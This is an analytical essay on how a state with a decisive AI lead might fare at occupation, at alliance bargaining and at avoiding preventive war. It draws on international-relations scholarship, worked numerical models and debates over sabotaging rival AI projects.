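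AI could also reduce the number of troops an occupier needs. A common rule of thumb, for which the evidence is weak, is 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. By that rule, Afghanistan, with about 30 million people at the height of the war, would have needed 600,000. Foreign and Afghan forces together came to a little over 400,000 on paper. If machines had let each soldier do the work of two, the rule would have required only 300,000.

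Occupying a large country would require a much greater saving in personnel. By the same rule, occupying China would take 28 million people, more than 20 times the number on active duty in the American armed forces. A tenfold saving would still leave 2.8 million. China's nuclear weapons would deter any attempt while they remained secure, so these figures matter only for an AI leader that had already overcome those weapons.

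### What can surveillance find out?

AI could replace some of the local knowledge that armies lost when they stopped travelling on foot. It can follow vehicles across a city, compare faces with a database and detect that two phones always travel together. It can also translate, so a patrol could talk to villagers without waiting for one of its few interpreters.

But robot patrols would be an extreme form of mechanisation. If Lyall and Wilson are right that soldiers learn from daily contact with people, replacing soldiers with robots would cut off that source of information, though the robots' sensors would add others. Sensors are good at showing where people go, but less good at showing who joined the guerrillas willingly and who might be persuaded to leave.

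Accuracy matters a lot because most people in any area are not insurgents. Suppose a province has a million adults, 5,000 of them insurgents, and an AI system correctly flags 95 per cent of the insurgents. The table shows what happens if it also wrongly flags 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

| | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Insurgents flagged | 4,750 | 4,750 |
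| Other people flagged | 9,950 | 995 |
| New insurgents per wrongly flagged person that would cancel the gain | 0.48 | 4.8 |

If the army detains everyone on the less accurate system's list, the policy fails once every two wrongful arrests drive about one relative or neighbour to join the insurgents. With the more accurate system, it would fail only if each wrongful arrest produced nearly five recruits, which seems unlikely. Better AI could therefore make a self-defeating policy effective, provided that the army knew the true error rate and acted only on good evidence.

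Armies may not be that careful. In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The magazine's sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a target, even though the army knew the system was wrong about roughly one in ten. The army denied using AI to identify militants.

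Insurgents would also adapt. The Taliban forced Afghan phone companies to switch off their towers at night so that nobody could report or track their movements. Villagers would still have to decide whether to share what they know. Informers need to believe that the guerrillas won't come back next month or next year, and an AI system can't give them that confidence if everyone expects the foreigners to leave.

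### Would AI choose a better strategy?

An AI adviser could have told American commanders by 1966 that the bombing was not working, but several people did tell them. Knowing the right strategy is often easier than adopting it. Arreguín-Toft points out that armies can't freely switch strategies, because they have trained and equipped themselves for a particular kind of war. American and Soviet forces prepared above all to fight each other in Europe. If the United States built its AI forces to deter China, it would have similar difficulty adapting them to a guerrilla war.

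The weaker side can use AI too. It only needs to make the occupation hard to sustain, and cheap drones and copied software may be good enough for that. If AI improved both sides' tactics equally, the stronger side's technological lead would help it less than expected.

### Do these defeats show that power is useless?

Wohlforth (2021) thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from such wars, because failure at the "near-impossible" is a bad measure of power. In *How (Not) to Evaluate U.S. Decline and the Emerging Great Power Rivalry*, an interview he gave as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, he said no other country had tried to install a democracy in a divided, landlocked society some 12,000 kilometres away. If a weightlifter who can lift 400 kilograms fails to lift 1,000, that reveals little about how he compares with lifters who have never attempted more than 300.

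He adds that fighting insurgents is especially hard for an army that tries to obey humanitarian law, and that much of what American power achieves goes unseen because it consists of preventing attacks. This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks defeat in Afghanistan made the United States weaker than China.

The weightlifting comparison is less helpful for predicting what a much larger lead would achieve. Someone who can lift 400 kilograms could lift 1,000 if they were two and a half times as strong. But it is doubtful that a state two and a half times as strong could have built a lasting Afghan government, because the problem was mostly not a lack of money or firepower. Spending more may even have made things worse, since some of the money fed the corruption that weakened the government.

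### Holding territory without consent

The argument so far assumes that the occupier needs people's cooperation, but many occupiers have done without it. Britain defeated the Boer guerrillas in South Africa in 1902 partly by putting their families in concentration camps, where, by Arreguín-Toft's account, as many as 28,000 women and children died. The Boer commanders had chosen guerrilla warfare partly because they trusted the British to treat their families decently. Nazi Germany extracted a large part of France's output during the Second World War, and most French people kept working.

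In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), Kalyvas argued that civilians tend to cooperate with whichever side firmly controls where they live, whatever their private sympathies. If so, an occupier can gain cooperation without being liked, but it must be present everywhere and able to protect or punish people reliably. Until now, that has taken a great many soldiers.

Automated policing could provide that presence more cheaply. Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and people to support them, and AI could deprive them of both. In the nineteenth-century Caucasus, Russian troops felled thousands of trees because the forests sheltered their enemies, and the resistance collapsed in 1859. Drones that could detect people through the leaves would have made the felling unnecessary. Cameras and payment records could reveal who buys food for fighters.

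The nearest example is Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. From about 2017, the authorities combined checkpoints, cameras and phone searches with a police database that flagged people for investigation. Documents leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists show that the database flagged about 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and that officials sent more than 15,000 of them to camps. Outside estimates of the total detained reach a million or more. China says there have been no terrorist attacks in the region since.

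Xinjiang shows that a government can suppress a hostile population with the help of such technology, but not that a foreign army could do the same at a distance. China already governed the region, had officials who spoke the language and never intended to leave. It also still needed many police. The regional authorities advertised about 100,000 security jobs in one year.

More capable AI might remove a restraint that Merom's argument relies on. Soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot, or tell journalists what they have seen, and their families vote. A government with automated police would need the cooperation of far fewer people at home to commit atrocities abroad. Democracies might still refuse to order them, but a dictatorship, or a small group that had seized power, would face fewer obstacles than any earlier conqueror.

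Automated control would also have weaknesses. Before October 2023, Israel watched the Gaza border with cameras, sensors and remotely operated guns. That month, Hamas used cheap drones to disable many of them, and thousands of attackers crossed. An occupier that depended on machines would have to protect their power supply and communications, and keep enough people nearby to respond when the machines failed. It would also struggle to reach guerrillas who took refuge in a nuclear-armed country, as the Taliban did in Pakistan.

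AI's effect would depend mostly on what the occupier wanted. Past conquerors usually needed local people to farm, pay taxes or work in factories, so those people could resist to some extent by working badly. If robots could do the work, a state that wanted only a country's minerals could fence off the mines and ignore everyone outside. Sullivan's distinction would still hold, but a conqueror could get more of what it might want by force alone, though not a willing ally or a self-supporting democracy.

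## Does international order need legitimacy as well as superior power?

After 1991 the United States led most other rich countries without occupying them. Their governments stayed in its alliances, hosted its troops and mostly followed rules it had helped to write. One explanation is that American power was so great that resisting it would have harmed them and probably failed. The other is that they consented, either because American leadership was restrained enough to be useful or because they considered it legitimate, meaning that they thought they ought to accept it.

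If superior power is enough to maintain order, a larger power gap should make other states more obedient to an AI leader. But if order also depends on their consent, a leader that stopped restraining itself might lose their cooperation even as its power grew.

### The material explanation

Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *International Relations Theory and the Case against Unilateralism*, argue that a coalition against the United States was very unlikely, however it behaved. From the seventeenth century to 1991, states formed such coalitions to stop a rising power from becoming dominant, not to bring down one that already was. Each potential member would also have been tempted to leave the effort to the others. And the United States could have responded to a challenge by spending more on defence, which took up only a small share of its GDP.

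They give another reason, unrelated to hopelessness. The other major powers had nuclear weapons or could build them quickly, so American strength did not threaten their survival. That would not hold for an AI leader that could disarm them. Other states would have much more reason to resist such a leader, though resisting would be harder.

### Restraint, protection and legitimacy

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) writes that a state that wins a major war can dominate the others, withdraw, or create rules that bind itself as well as them. Such rules "limit the returns to power", so a weaker state that loses one dispute knows it has not lost everything. The leading state gives up some freedom in exchange for arrangements that may outlast its predominance. Ikenberry thinks the United States made this bargain after 1945 through NATO, the United Nations and the new economic institutions. He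 also thinks democracies make more credible promises, because foreigners can see how they make decisions and try to influence the outcome.

In his view, NATO outlived the Soviet Union because of these institutions, which also help explain why Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany in the alliance. But the Soviet Union was also in deep economic trouble by then and had few alternatives.

David Lake, another political scientist, describes authority as an exchange in which one state gives up some sovereignty in return for another's protection. He measures this authority by American military bases, exchange-rate links and dependence on American trade. *Escape from the State of Nature* (Lake 2007) finds that states under another's authority spend significantly less of their GDP on defence. This is consistent with a voluntary exchange, but a state might also spend little because a stronger one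 kept it weak.

A better test of consent is what happens when a state tries to leave. In September 1991 the Philippine Senate refused to renew the lease of Subic Bay, one of the largest American bases abroad, and the United States left the next year. When Hungary tried to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956, Soviet troops invaded. The Philippine case is not conclusive, since Washington needed the base less after the Cold War. Still, a poor ally refused the sole superpower at the height of its power and suffered little for it. The Philippines let American forces back into several of its bases after 2014, when it wanted help against China.

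Finnemore (2008) argues in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity* that a sole superpower must legitimate its power to use it well. This gives other states some control, because only they can grant legitimacy. The institutions the superpower creates to gain legitimacy also develop rules of their own that it finds hard to manage. The superpower is then tempted to break its rules while praising them. A little hypocrisy can reconcile its ideals with its interests, but too much makes others stop believing in the rules.

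Crooked Timber's *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (2013) quotes an essay by Finnemore and Henry Farrell arguing that American hypocrisy matters more than other countries' because the United States built the order most of the world lives in. That autumn, the press reported that American intelligence had monitored German chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. The hypocrisy did the United States some harm, but not a lot. Germany told the CIA's chief officer in Berlin to leave the following year, but kept sharing intelligence with the United States.

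Some of these accounts rely on legitimacy less than their language suggests. An ally that accepts American leadership in return for protection or predictable rules is still acting out of self-interest, and may stop cooperating when the benefits stop. Finnemore's argument differs because it includes states that follow rules they have come to believe in.

Reich and Lebow (2017), in *Influence and Hegemony*, doubt that the international order depended on American leadership. They argue that American hegemony ended soon after the Second World War, that the United States has often undermined the order it claimed to uphold, and that Europe and China have done much of the work to maintain it. They may underrate American military protection, but they are right that economic rules can survive without one state enforcing them.

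### The Iraq War

The 2003 Iraq War is a useful test because the United States invaded without clear authorisation from the UN Security Council. We would expect allies to have complied, or at least not got in the way, if power was enough, and to have withheld help if consent mattered.

Other governments gave the United States much less support for the 2003 invasion of Iraq than for the 1991 war, which the UN Security Council had authorised. For the 1991 war, they pledged about $54 billion towards a cost of roughly $61 billion. In 2003 the United States and Britain supplied nearly all the invading troops, and American taxpayers paid most of the bill. France and Germany campaigned against the war, and Turkey refused to let American troops invade from its territory.

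Brooks and Wohlforth reply that governments objected to the war itself more than to the lack of a UN vote. Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, said he would oppose an invasion even if the Council approved it, and he was trying to win back anti-war voters before an election. France's president, Jacques Chirac, expected a long, bloody occupation that would make terrorism worse. Similarly, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, which were among the largest contributors in 1991, had the most to lose if Iraq won.

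Even governments that opposed the Iraq war did little to stop it. Germany let American forces use its airspace and their bases on its territory, and German soldiers guarded some of those bases. In May 2003 the Security Council recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers, with no votes against. The war therefore supports a limited version of the consent theory. Allies made the war more expensive by refusing money and troops, but they could not or would not prevent it.

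Many scholars feared that a state breaking one set of rules would lose trust everywhere. Brooks and Wohlforth cite work by George Downs and Michael Jones suggesting that states have a separate reputation for each kind of agreement. A government might distrust Washington at the United Nations but still rely on its promises about trade.

They add that a leading state may even bring about new rules by acting alone. They read Security Council Resolution 1373, passed after the attacks of September 2001, as endorsing force against states that harbour terrorists. This reading goes beyond the text, which reaffirms the right of self-defence and orders states to deny terrorists refuge but does not authorise an invasion. Still, few governments objected when the United States invaded Afghanistan.

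### Allies and American policy in 2025–26

The theory of separate reputations faced a harder test in 2025, when the United States changed its policy on trade, defence and territory at the same time. In April President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, including allies. The European Union prepared to retaliate but in July accepted a 15 per cent tariff on most of its exports. Its trade commissioner said security and the war in Ukraine were part of the reason. NATO members had also agreed in June to raise their core defence spending to 3.5 per cent of GDP by 2035, as Trump had demanded.

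China answered with tariffs of its own and restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many American factories need. Washington cut its tariffs on China within weeks. The difference between the European and Chinese responses favours the material explanation. China does not admire American leadership, but it got a quick concession by withholding something hard to replace. The EU had economic leverage too, but it needed American protection.

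In January 2026 Trump threatened to impose tariffs on eight European countries until Denmark agreed to sell Greenland, its self-governing territory. Denmark refused, other European governments supported it, and the EU again prepared to retaliate. Trump dropped the threat four days after making it, though financial markets had also fallen, so European resistance may not have been the only reason. The power gap had hardly changed since July, but European governments that had accepted a tariff would not trade away territory.

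Allies have also begun to reduce their dependence on the United States. The EU created a €150 billion loan fund for weapons, and generally limits parts from outside Europe to 35 per cent of a weapon's cost. Such programmes take years to have much effect. Material power therefore seems to explain what allies did in the first few months, while the loss of trust may show mainly in what they build over the next decade.

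### Does consent explain American military predominance?

In *On American Hegemony, Part I*, a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, Nexon argues that the United States had by far the strongest armed forces because other rich countries accepted its leadership and armed less than they could have. He concludes that "hegemony explains military unipolarity", whereas most people assume that the United States led because its forces were so strong.

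His evidence is the difference between shares of world output and shares of military spending. The United States had 20 to 25 per cent of world output for most of the period after 1992 but about 40 per cent of military spending. Together with the EU, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, it had about 80 per cent of output in 1993 and nearly 60 per cent in 2017. The others could have paid for far larger forces but saw American leadership as less threatening than the alternatives.

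Nexon puts the core allies' share of military spending at another 20 to 25 per cent. Suppose the United States spends 40, its allies 22 and everyone else 38. If the allies doubled their spending to 44, the American share would fall to 33 per cent. If they also became rivals, the United States' opponents would spend 82, about twice as much as it did.

A materialist can reply that America's allies would have needed a long time to turn money into forces equal to its own. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth 2009) reports that the United States spent $75.5 billion on military research in 2004, while Britain, France, Germany and Japan together spent $10.5 billion. The allies would also have had to act as one, and countries near Russia or China might have feared their neighbours more than the United States. The allies' low spending could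 simply mean that they felt safe after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Nexon's argument is strongest for the American share of world military spending, which depends on how much many rich countries choose to spend. It is weaker for the American lead over the second-ranked state, because no single ally could have come close to American spending. His argument also implies that Trump's success in making allies spend more could shrink the American lead.

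### Which needs could AI end?

An AI leader that still depends on allies has to bargain with them, whether or not it cares about legitimacy. Advanced chips come mostly from Taiwan, and the machines that make them come from the Netherlands. Those machines contain light sources made in San Diego, so the United States could also cut off the Dutch. Because each side can hurt the other, both have a reason to keep the bargain.

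The times in this table are rough guesses, based on the assumptions that AI can do most engineering and that capable robots arrive within a few years.

| What the leader needs | Could AI and robots end the need? | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers for AI | Yes, if the government or customers at home paid for the chips | A few years |
| Chips made abroad | Yes, once it had enough factories at home | 5 to 10 years |
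| Chip-making machines | Yes, but the skill comes from long practice | 5 to 15 years |
| Foreign factories | Mostly, if robots can do physical work | 10 years or more |
| Imported minerals | Partly, through substitutes and recycling | 10 years or more |
| Overseas bases | Partly, through satellites and long-range drones | Perhaps never entirely |

The Taiwanese company TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and began mass production there at the end of 2024, using proven technology. The most advanced chip-printing machines took 22 years to develop, from when a research consortium began work on them in 1997 to when chips made with them reached the market in 2019. If AI made every stage four times as fast, that would take five and a half years. The need for bases may last longest, because even uncrewed ships and aircraft need fuel, repairs and ammunition.

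A supplier can lose its bargaining power before the leader has replaced what it supplies. Suppose a cut-off would cost the leader $200 billion a year. If a replacement would take ten years, the supplier can threaten a loss of up to $2 trillion. If AI reduced that time to two years, the possible loss would fall to $400 billion, even if the leader had not yet built anything. Stockpiles and machines already in use would reduce the loss further.

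### Would restraint stay credible?

Ikenberry expects a wider power gap to make a bargain over rules easier, because the leader has more to offer and weaker states have more reason to want protection from its domination. But the leader bargains partly because it expects its advantage to fade and wants rules that will still favour it later. A state leading in AI might expect its advantage to last or grow, which would weaken that motive.

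A simple example compares rules with domination over ten years. Rules bring the leader 6 units a year, even after its lead has gone. Domination brings 10 units a year if the lead lasts. If the lead fades, domination brings 10 units in the first year and 1 less each year after that. Forcing others to obey costs 5 units a year, or only 1 with cheap AI surveillance and weapons. The leader stops dominating when this cost exceeds the gain.

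| | Force costs 5 a year | Force costs 1 a year | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead fades | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Lead lasts | 50 | 90 | 60 |

With these numbers, domination yields more only if the lead lasts and using force takes few resources. AI might make both true. A leader could still prefer rules out of principle, but other governments would have to trust that its successors would share that principle.

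Scholars have disagreed about how a sole superpower would use its freedom. Ikenberry and colleagues write that it might provide more of what everyone needs, such as open trade and security, or push more of the costs onto others. They report Michael Mastanduno's finding that the United States did both. They also summarise Robert Jervis's argument that a sole superpower has strong incentives to change the international order, because nobody can stop it and its fears grow along with its interests.

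Guaranteed access to AI could give allies some protection. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using one of Anthropic's models for over two weeks, so allies know it can cut them off. A treaty could promise them access, but a leader that no longer needed them could break it. Giving allies copies of the models and enough chips to run them would protect them better, because the leader could not easily take these back. But the copies would soon be out of date, and handing over each new model would narrow the leader's advantage.

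Allies could also demand shared control of the largest data centres. Britain had a similar arrangement from 1958 to 1963, when it hosted American Thor nuclear missiles that could be launched only if an officer from each country turned a key. Shared control would work only if the leader had no comparable capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that at most 18 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China. Allies would therefore need a say over data centres in the United States, and some way to stop the US government from overriding them.

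Courts, legislatures and voters in the leading country might also restrain it. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that Trump had exceeded his legal powers in imposing many of his tariffs, but the same day he announced a new worldwide tariff under another law. Domestic checks can also stop a leading country from binding itself to international institutions, as when the Senate kept the United States out of the League of Nations after the First World War. Jack Snyder, Robert Shapiro and Yaeli Bloch-Elkon found, according to Ikenberry and colleagues, that the Bush administration used the freedom of being the only superpower to pursue a riskier foreign policy than the Cold War would have allowed. A much larger lead could weaken domestic checks further, especially if the government no longer needed many of its own citizens as soldiers or taxpayers.

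Allies would have the best chance of obtaining such safeguards while the leader still needed their help. The Netherlands, for example, could make future sales of chip-making machines conditional on joint control of the data centres that use the chips. It would have to act with Japan and Taiwan, since Washington could put heavy pressure on any one of them on its own. All three also depend on American protection.

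## Does peace become more or less likely as one state nears decisive advantage?

Allies can bargain with an AI leader while it still needs their help. A rival has a harder choice between accepting second place and attacking before the lead becomes overwhelming. A state still approaching decisive advantage may be in more danger of war than one that has already reached it. Wohlforth's argument that American predominance was peaceful seems to imply that a bigger lead would make rivals more willing to accept second place, but he was describing a lead that already existed.

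### Which parts of Wohlforth's argument depend on the gap?

In a passage that Monteiro quotes, Wohlforth gives two reasons why a wide enough lead favors peace. First, states have often fought over which of them should lead, and a very wide lead removes this motive because no other state expects to win. Second, weaker states do better to side with the leader "as long as the expected costs of balancing remain prohibitive".

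His other reasons have little to do with the size of the lead. American alliances meant that other major powers did not need to arm against one another, and a wider lead would not help if the United States brought its forces home. Wohlforth therefore thought American withdrawal was the main threat to the arrangement. An AI leader that no longer needed foreign bases or suppliers might be more tempted to withdraw.

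Other states may also have resisted more than he thought. Christopher Layne argues in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* that the lack of a new balance of power doesn't prove that no state tried to create one. He points to "leash-slipping", in which states that don't fear an attack by the leader still build up their strength so they can act independently of the leader. The European Union's loan fund for weapons looks like a recent example.

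At first sight, an extreme gap strengthens the two reasons that depend on size. If nobody would challenge a state with twice its output, nobody would challenge one with 20 times its output and the means to disarm every army. But this conclusion needs three premises:

- The gap already exists.
- Everyone can see it.
- The weaker states can live with the leader.

Wohlforth could mostly take these conditions for granted in 1999. The American lead had opened largely because the Soviet Union collapsed, so no rival had a chance to prevent it. Other governments could count American aircraft carriers, and those with nuclear weapons did not have to fear conquest. An AI lead would have to grow while a nuclear-armed rival could still try to prevent it, and much of it would be hidden inside data centres.

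### The commitment problem

A state that expects to become much weaker may prefer a war now to peace on worse terms later. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so a deal could leave both better off. But the rising state would have to promise not to exploit its future strength, and once it was strong nothing would hold it to that promise. James Fearon made this argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

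Suppose a leader and a follower divide a prize worth 1 a year for ten years, such as influence over a region. If they fight, the winner takes all of it for the remaining years. The follower has a 0.4 chance of winning now, but AI will reduce this to 0.05 after the first year. War would do the follower damage worth 0.5.

- **Fighting now** is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.5 = 3.5 to the follower.
- **Accepting decline** is worth at most 1. The leader could hand over the whole of the first year's prize. From the second year, war would be worth 0.05 × 9 − 0.5 = −0.05 to the follower, so it could no longer credibly threaten one, and the leader would not need to give it anything.

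Both sides could do better than war. If the leader also loses 0.5 by fighting, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5 from war. If it instead gave the follower 0.4 every year, the follower would get 4 in total and the leader 6. But the leader would gain by stopping this in the second year, and the follower knows that.

The table shows what happens when the follower declines more slowly or by less, or when war costs more. If the follower waits, it can get at most the first year's prize plus whatever its threat of war is still worth in the second year.

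| Follower's chance of winning | Cost of war | Fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.4 to 0.05 in one year | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | Fight |
| Falls from 0.4 to 0.3 in one year, then stays there | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 | Fight |
| Falls from 0.4 to 0.05 over ten years | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 | Wait |
| Falls from 0.4 to 0.05 in one year | 5 | −1 | 1 | Wait |

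The speed of the follower's decline matters more than the final size of the gap. A gradual loss of 35 percentage points need not lead to war, even though a sudden loss of ten does. When the decline is gradual, the follower can still threaten war in the second year, so the leader has to keep offering it a share.

The follower will also fight only if it starts with a reasonable chance of winning. If its chance were below 0.15, fighting at a cost of 0.5 would be worth less than 1, and the leader could buy it off in the first year. This supports Wohlforth's view of gaps that are already wide. The danger comes when the follower can still fight but expects it soon won't be able to.

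Nuclear weapons make war much more destructive. In the first row of the table, fighting stops being worthwhile once the damage to the follower reaches 3. But whether a given amount of damage deters the follower depends on the stakes. If the follower feared for its independence, the prize might be worth 2 a year. Fighting would then be worth 0.4 × 20 − 5 = 3 even if the damage were 5, against at most 2 from waiting. A leader that seemed about to disarm its rival would raise the stakes in this way, so the survivability of nuclear arsenals affects the chance of war as well as the size of the power gap.

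A brief advantage can also tempt the leader to attack. Suppose the leader's chance of winning is 0.95 this year but will fall to 0.6 once the follower has copied its technology. If fighting causes losses worth 0.5, attacking now is worth 9 to the leader and waiting is worth at most 5.9. General Groves reasoned similarly when he suggested destroying other countries' ability to build atomic weapons. Rivals currently copy AI models within about six months, so an attack by the leader may be as great a danger as an attack by the follower.

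### Japan in 1941 and the Soviet Union in 1989

Japan attacked the United States in 1941 although, on Maddison's figures, the American economy was about five times the size of Japan's. Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to have about 70 per cent of American naval strength at the end of that year but only 30 per cent by 1944, because Congress had ordered an enormous new fleet. In the summer of 1941, the United States also cut off oil exports to Japan, which had supplied about four-fifths of the country's oil. Japan's leaders hoped to win some quick victories and then negotiate.

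Japan's leaders were badly wrong, but their decision to attack is strong evidence against the idea that a wide, visible gap in output is enough to discourage a challenge. The oil embargo is also an uncomfortable precedent for restrictions on chips. Monteiro argues that a leading state that tries to contain rising powers' economic growth gives them a reason to build up their armed forces. The comparison has limits, since Japan's navy would have run out of fuel within a couple of years, whereas China's economy can function without the best AI chips.

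The Soviet Union declined even more dramatically between 1989 and 1991, but it did not start a war. Its leaders did not want one, and fighting a nuclear-armed alliance would have been ruinous. Its own nuclear arsenal also protected it from invasion after it lost its allies. A rival of an AI leader would be in a similar position as long as it trusted its nuclear deterrent.

### Can rivals tell how close the leader is?

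Both sides in the worked example know exactly how fast the follower is declining, but real governments would have to guess. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps considers the uncertain period before AGI more dangerous than its arrival. Governments can count missiles, but AI progress is harder to observe because it is mostly in data, private code and privately owned computers. She notes that the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, when neither knew much about the other's capabilities and intentions.

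Even testing a rival's model may not reveal what it can do. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), points out that a model may fail a task when it reasons briefly but succeed with enough computing power. A country with more chips might therefore get results that a rival could not reproduce with the same model.

They also imagine AI making research into undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of the 12 planned American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. A government that thought its rival was doing such research in secret could not be sure its own submarines were still safe.

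Mistaken fears can start a war. Suppose the follower in the worked example doesn't know whether the leader is about to make a breakthrough. Without one, the follower's chance of winning stays at 0.4. If the damage from war would be 0.5, the follower should attack when it thinks a breakthrough is more than about 19 per cent likely. If the damage would be 2.5, that threshold rises to about 55 per cent, and at 3 or more the follower should not attack at all. A follower that expected little damage might therefore fight over a breakthrough that was never going to happen.

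Fearon thinks that such fears would be largely unjustified, because a country with well-protected nuclear forces would remain very dangerous to attack. According to the collection's editors, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, warns that a government might attack because it feared an AI-assisted first strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible. The two views are compatible, because a government could act on a mistaken fear even if Fearon is right about the technology.

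A leading state can't necessarily reduce tensions by revealing how far ahead it is. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missiles, and many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in his favour. In October 1961 the Kennedy administration announced that the United States was far ahead. The next year Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba. Many historians think he did this partly to make up for the weakness the Americans had exposed, though he also wanted to protect Cuba.

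Kreps recommends moving quickly through the uncertain period, with enough openness for governments to follow one another's progress. She thinks AGI could then help them predict how a crisis would develop. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that the speed of competition is dangerous because it encourages companies and countries to neglect safety. The commitment problem is another objection, since faster progress would shorten the period of uncertainty but could also make a follower's decline more sudden. Kreps's advice is therefore much safer if both countries reach AGI at about the same time than if one gets there well ahead.

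### Is peace among great powers the right measure?

The leader might get through the transition without a major war and have no great-power rival left. Monteiro argues that a state in that position may still fight weaker ones. The United States fought four wars against other states in the first two decades of unipolarity: over Kuwait in 1991, over Kosovo in 1999, in Afghanistan from 2001 and in Iraq from 2003. By his count, it was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War. Those two decades made up less than 10 per cent of American history but more than 25 per cent of its time at war.

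Counting years of war gives a small war the same weight as an enormous one. If a rivalry between great powers carried a 1 per cent chance each year of a nuclear war that killed 100 million people, the expected toll would be a million deaths a year. That is more than most estimates of direct deaths in the Iraq and Afghan wars over two decades. A world with more frequent small wars could therefore still be much safer overall, as Wohlforth's argument would suggest, though not for the countries where the leading state chose to fight.

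Monteiro expects the type of war to depend on the leading state's strategy. A leading state that defends the existing order, or tries to change it in its own favour, will fight weaker states that resist. If it withdraws, the weaker states will fight one another. He doesn't expect any of the three strategies to bring general peace.

His theory assumes that nuclear-armed states can deter the leader. If AI allowed the leader to disarm them, his eight "major powers" would become minor powers, the kind of state the United States has fought since 1991. The leader could safely attack more countries, but it might need to fight fewer wars, because a government that could neither win nor retaliate might give in to threats. A count of wars would then show an improvement even if the leader was taking territory or replacing governments.

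Weaker states could more easily live with such a leader if they trusted it to show restraint. If they didn't, they would have good reason to seek new deterrents, such as hidden nuclear devices or biological weapons, before it could stop them. The leader might then attack to prevent that. It could also attack on false information, as the United States did in 2003 when it invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed.

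### Could threats of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that fear of attack could prevent a dangerous bid for dominance. They think no great power would let a rival reach superintelligence first, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. The other powers would sabotage the rival's project, and if every government expects this, none has much reason to try. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations among the AI powers.

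A rival could begin by spying on a project and secretly sabotaging its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supply with cyber weapons, and finally with missiles. To stop this becoming a general war, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that governments explain in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection of their activities.

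A follower loses less through sabotage than through preventive war, and sabotage also makes the follower's decline more gradual by delaying the leader. If sabotage worked reliably, it could remove the reason for a larger war.

Iskander Rehman, Michael Mazarr and Mueller, all then at RAND, soon objected that the analogy with nuclear deterrence is misleading. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it can wait, but a country relying on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds. That gives it a reason to attack early, when it knows least about what the rival has achieved.

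It is also hard to say which step should trigger an attack. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, warned in 2025 that intelligence agencies could miss a software breakthrough, which may not need new buildings, or mistake ordinary progress for one. Even if governments agreed that AI doing its own research was the danger sign, they might not know when to act. Anthropic reported a rapid rise in Claude's share of its research, but the rise had no obvious point at which Beijing should have acted.

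Sabotage might not achieve much either. On Epoch's figures, China would have to disable 86 per cent of American computing capacity to bring it down to China's level, which would be an act of war. It could instead target the most advanced project, but the developer could keep copies of the model elsewhere and resume training. The leader would also learn from each attack which defences to improve.

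Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics later in 2025, arguing that threats can deter even if nobody has defined the line exactly, and that large AI projects employ too many people and use too much equipment to stay hidden from spies. They also thought the alternatives were worse. Their reply is reasonable, since nuclear deterrence has survived plenty of ambiguity, but a vague threat works best against a government that has little to gain by testing it. A leading state that expected decisive advantage within months might take the risk.

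History offers few close parallels. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010. In both cases stronger states attacked a weaker one that had no nuclear weapons. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but President Johnson's government decided against it. To stop an AI leader, a weaker state would have to attack a stronger one that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

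Mueller sorts the possible ways to avert such attacks into three groups: making them likely to fail, threatening to punish them, and offering the potential attacker something better. Punishment is difficult if the attack is secret and the victim can't prove who was responsible. Better protection could also provoke an attack. If the leader started moving its data centres underground, its rival might attack before the move was finished.

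CNAS recommends that American officials run an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. As the leading country, the United States would have to fear the same kind of intervention from China.

### Slowing down by agreement

The worked example suggests that slowing AI progress could prevent war without sabotage, because the follower had no reason to fight when its decline took ten years. An agreement could have this effect if it gave the follower time to catch up or to protect its nuclear forces. But it would have to hold the leader back for years, which would raise the same commitment problem it was meant to solve.

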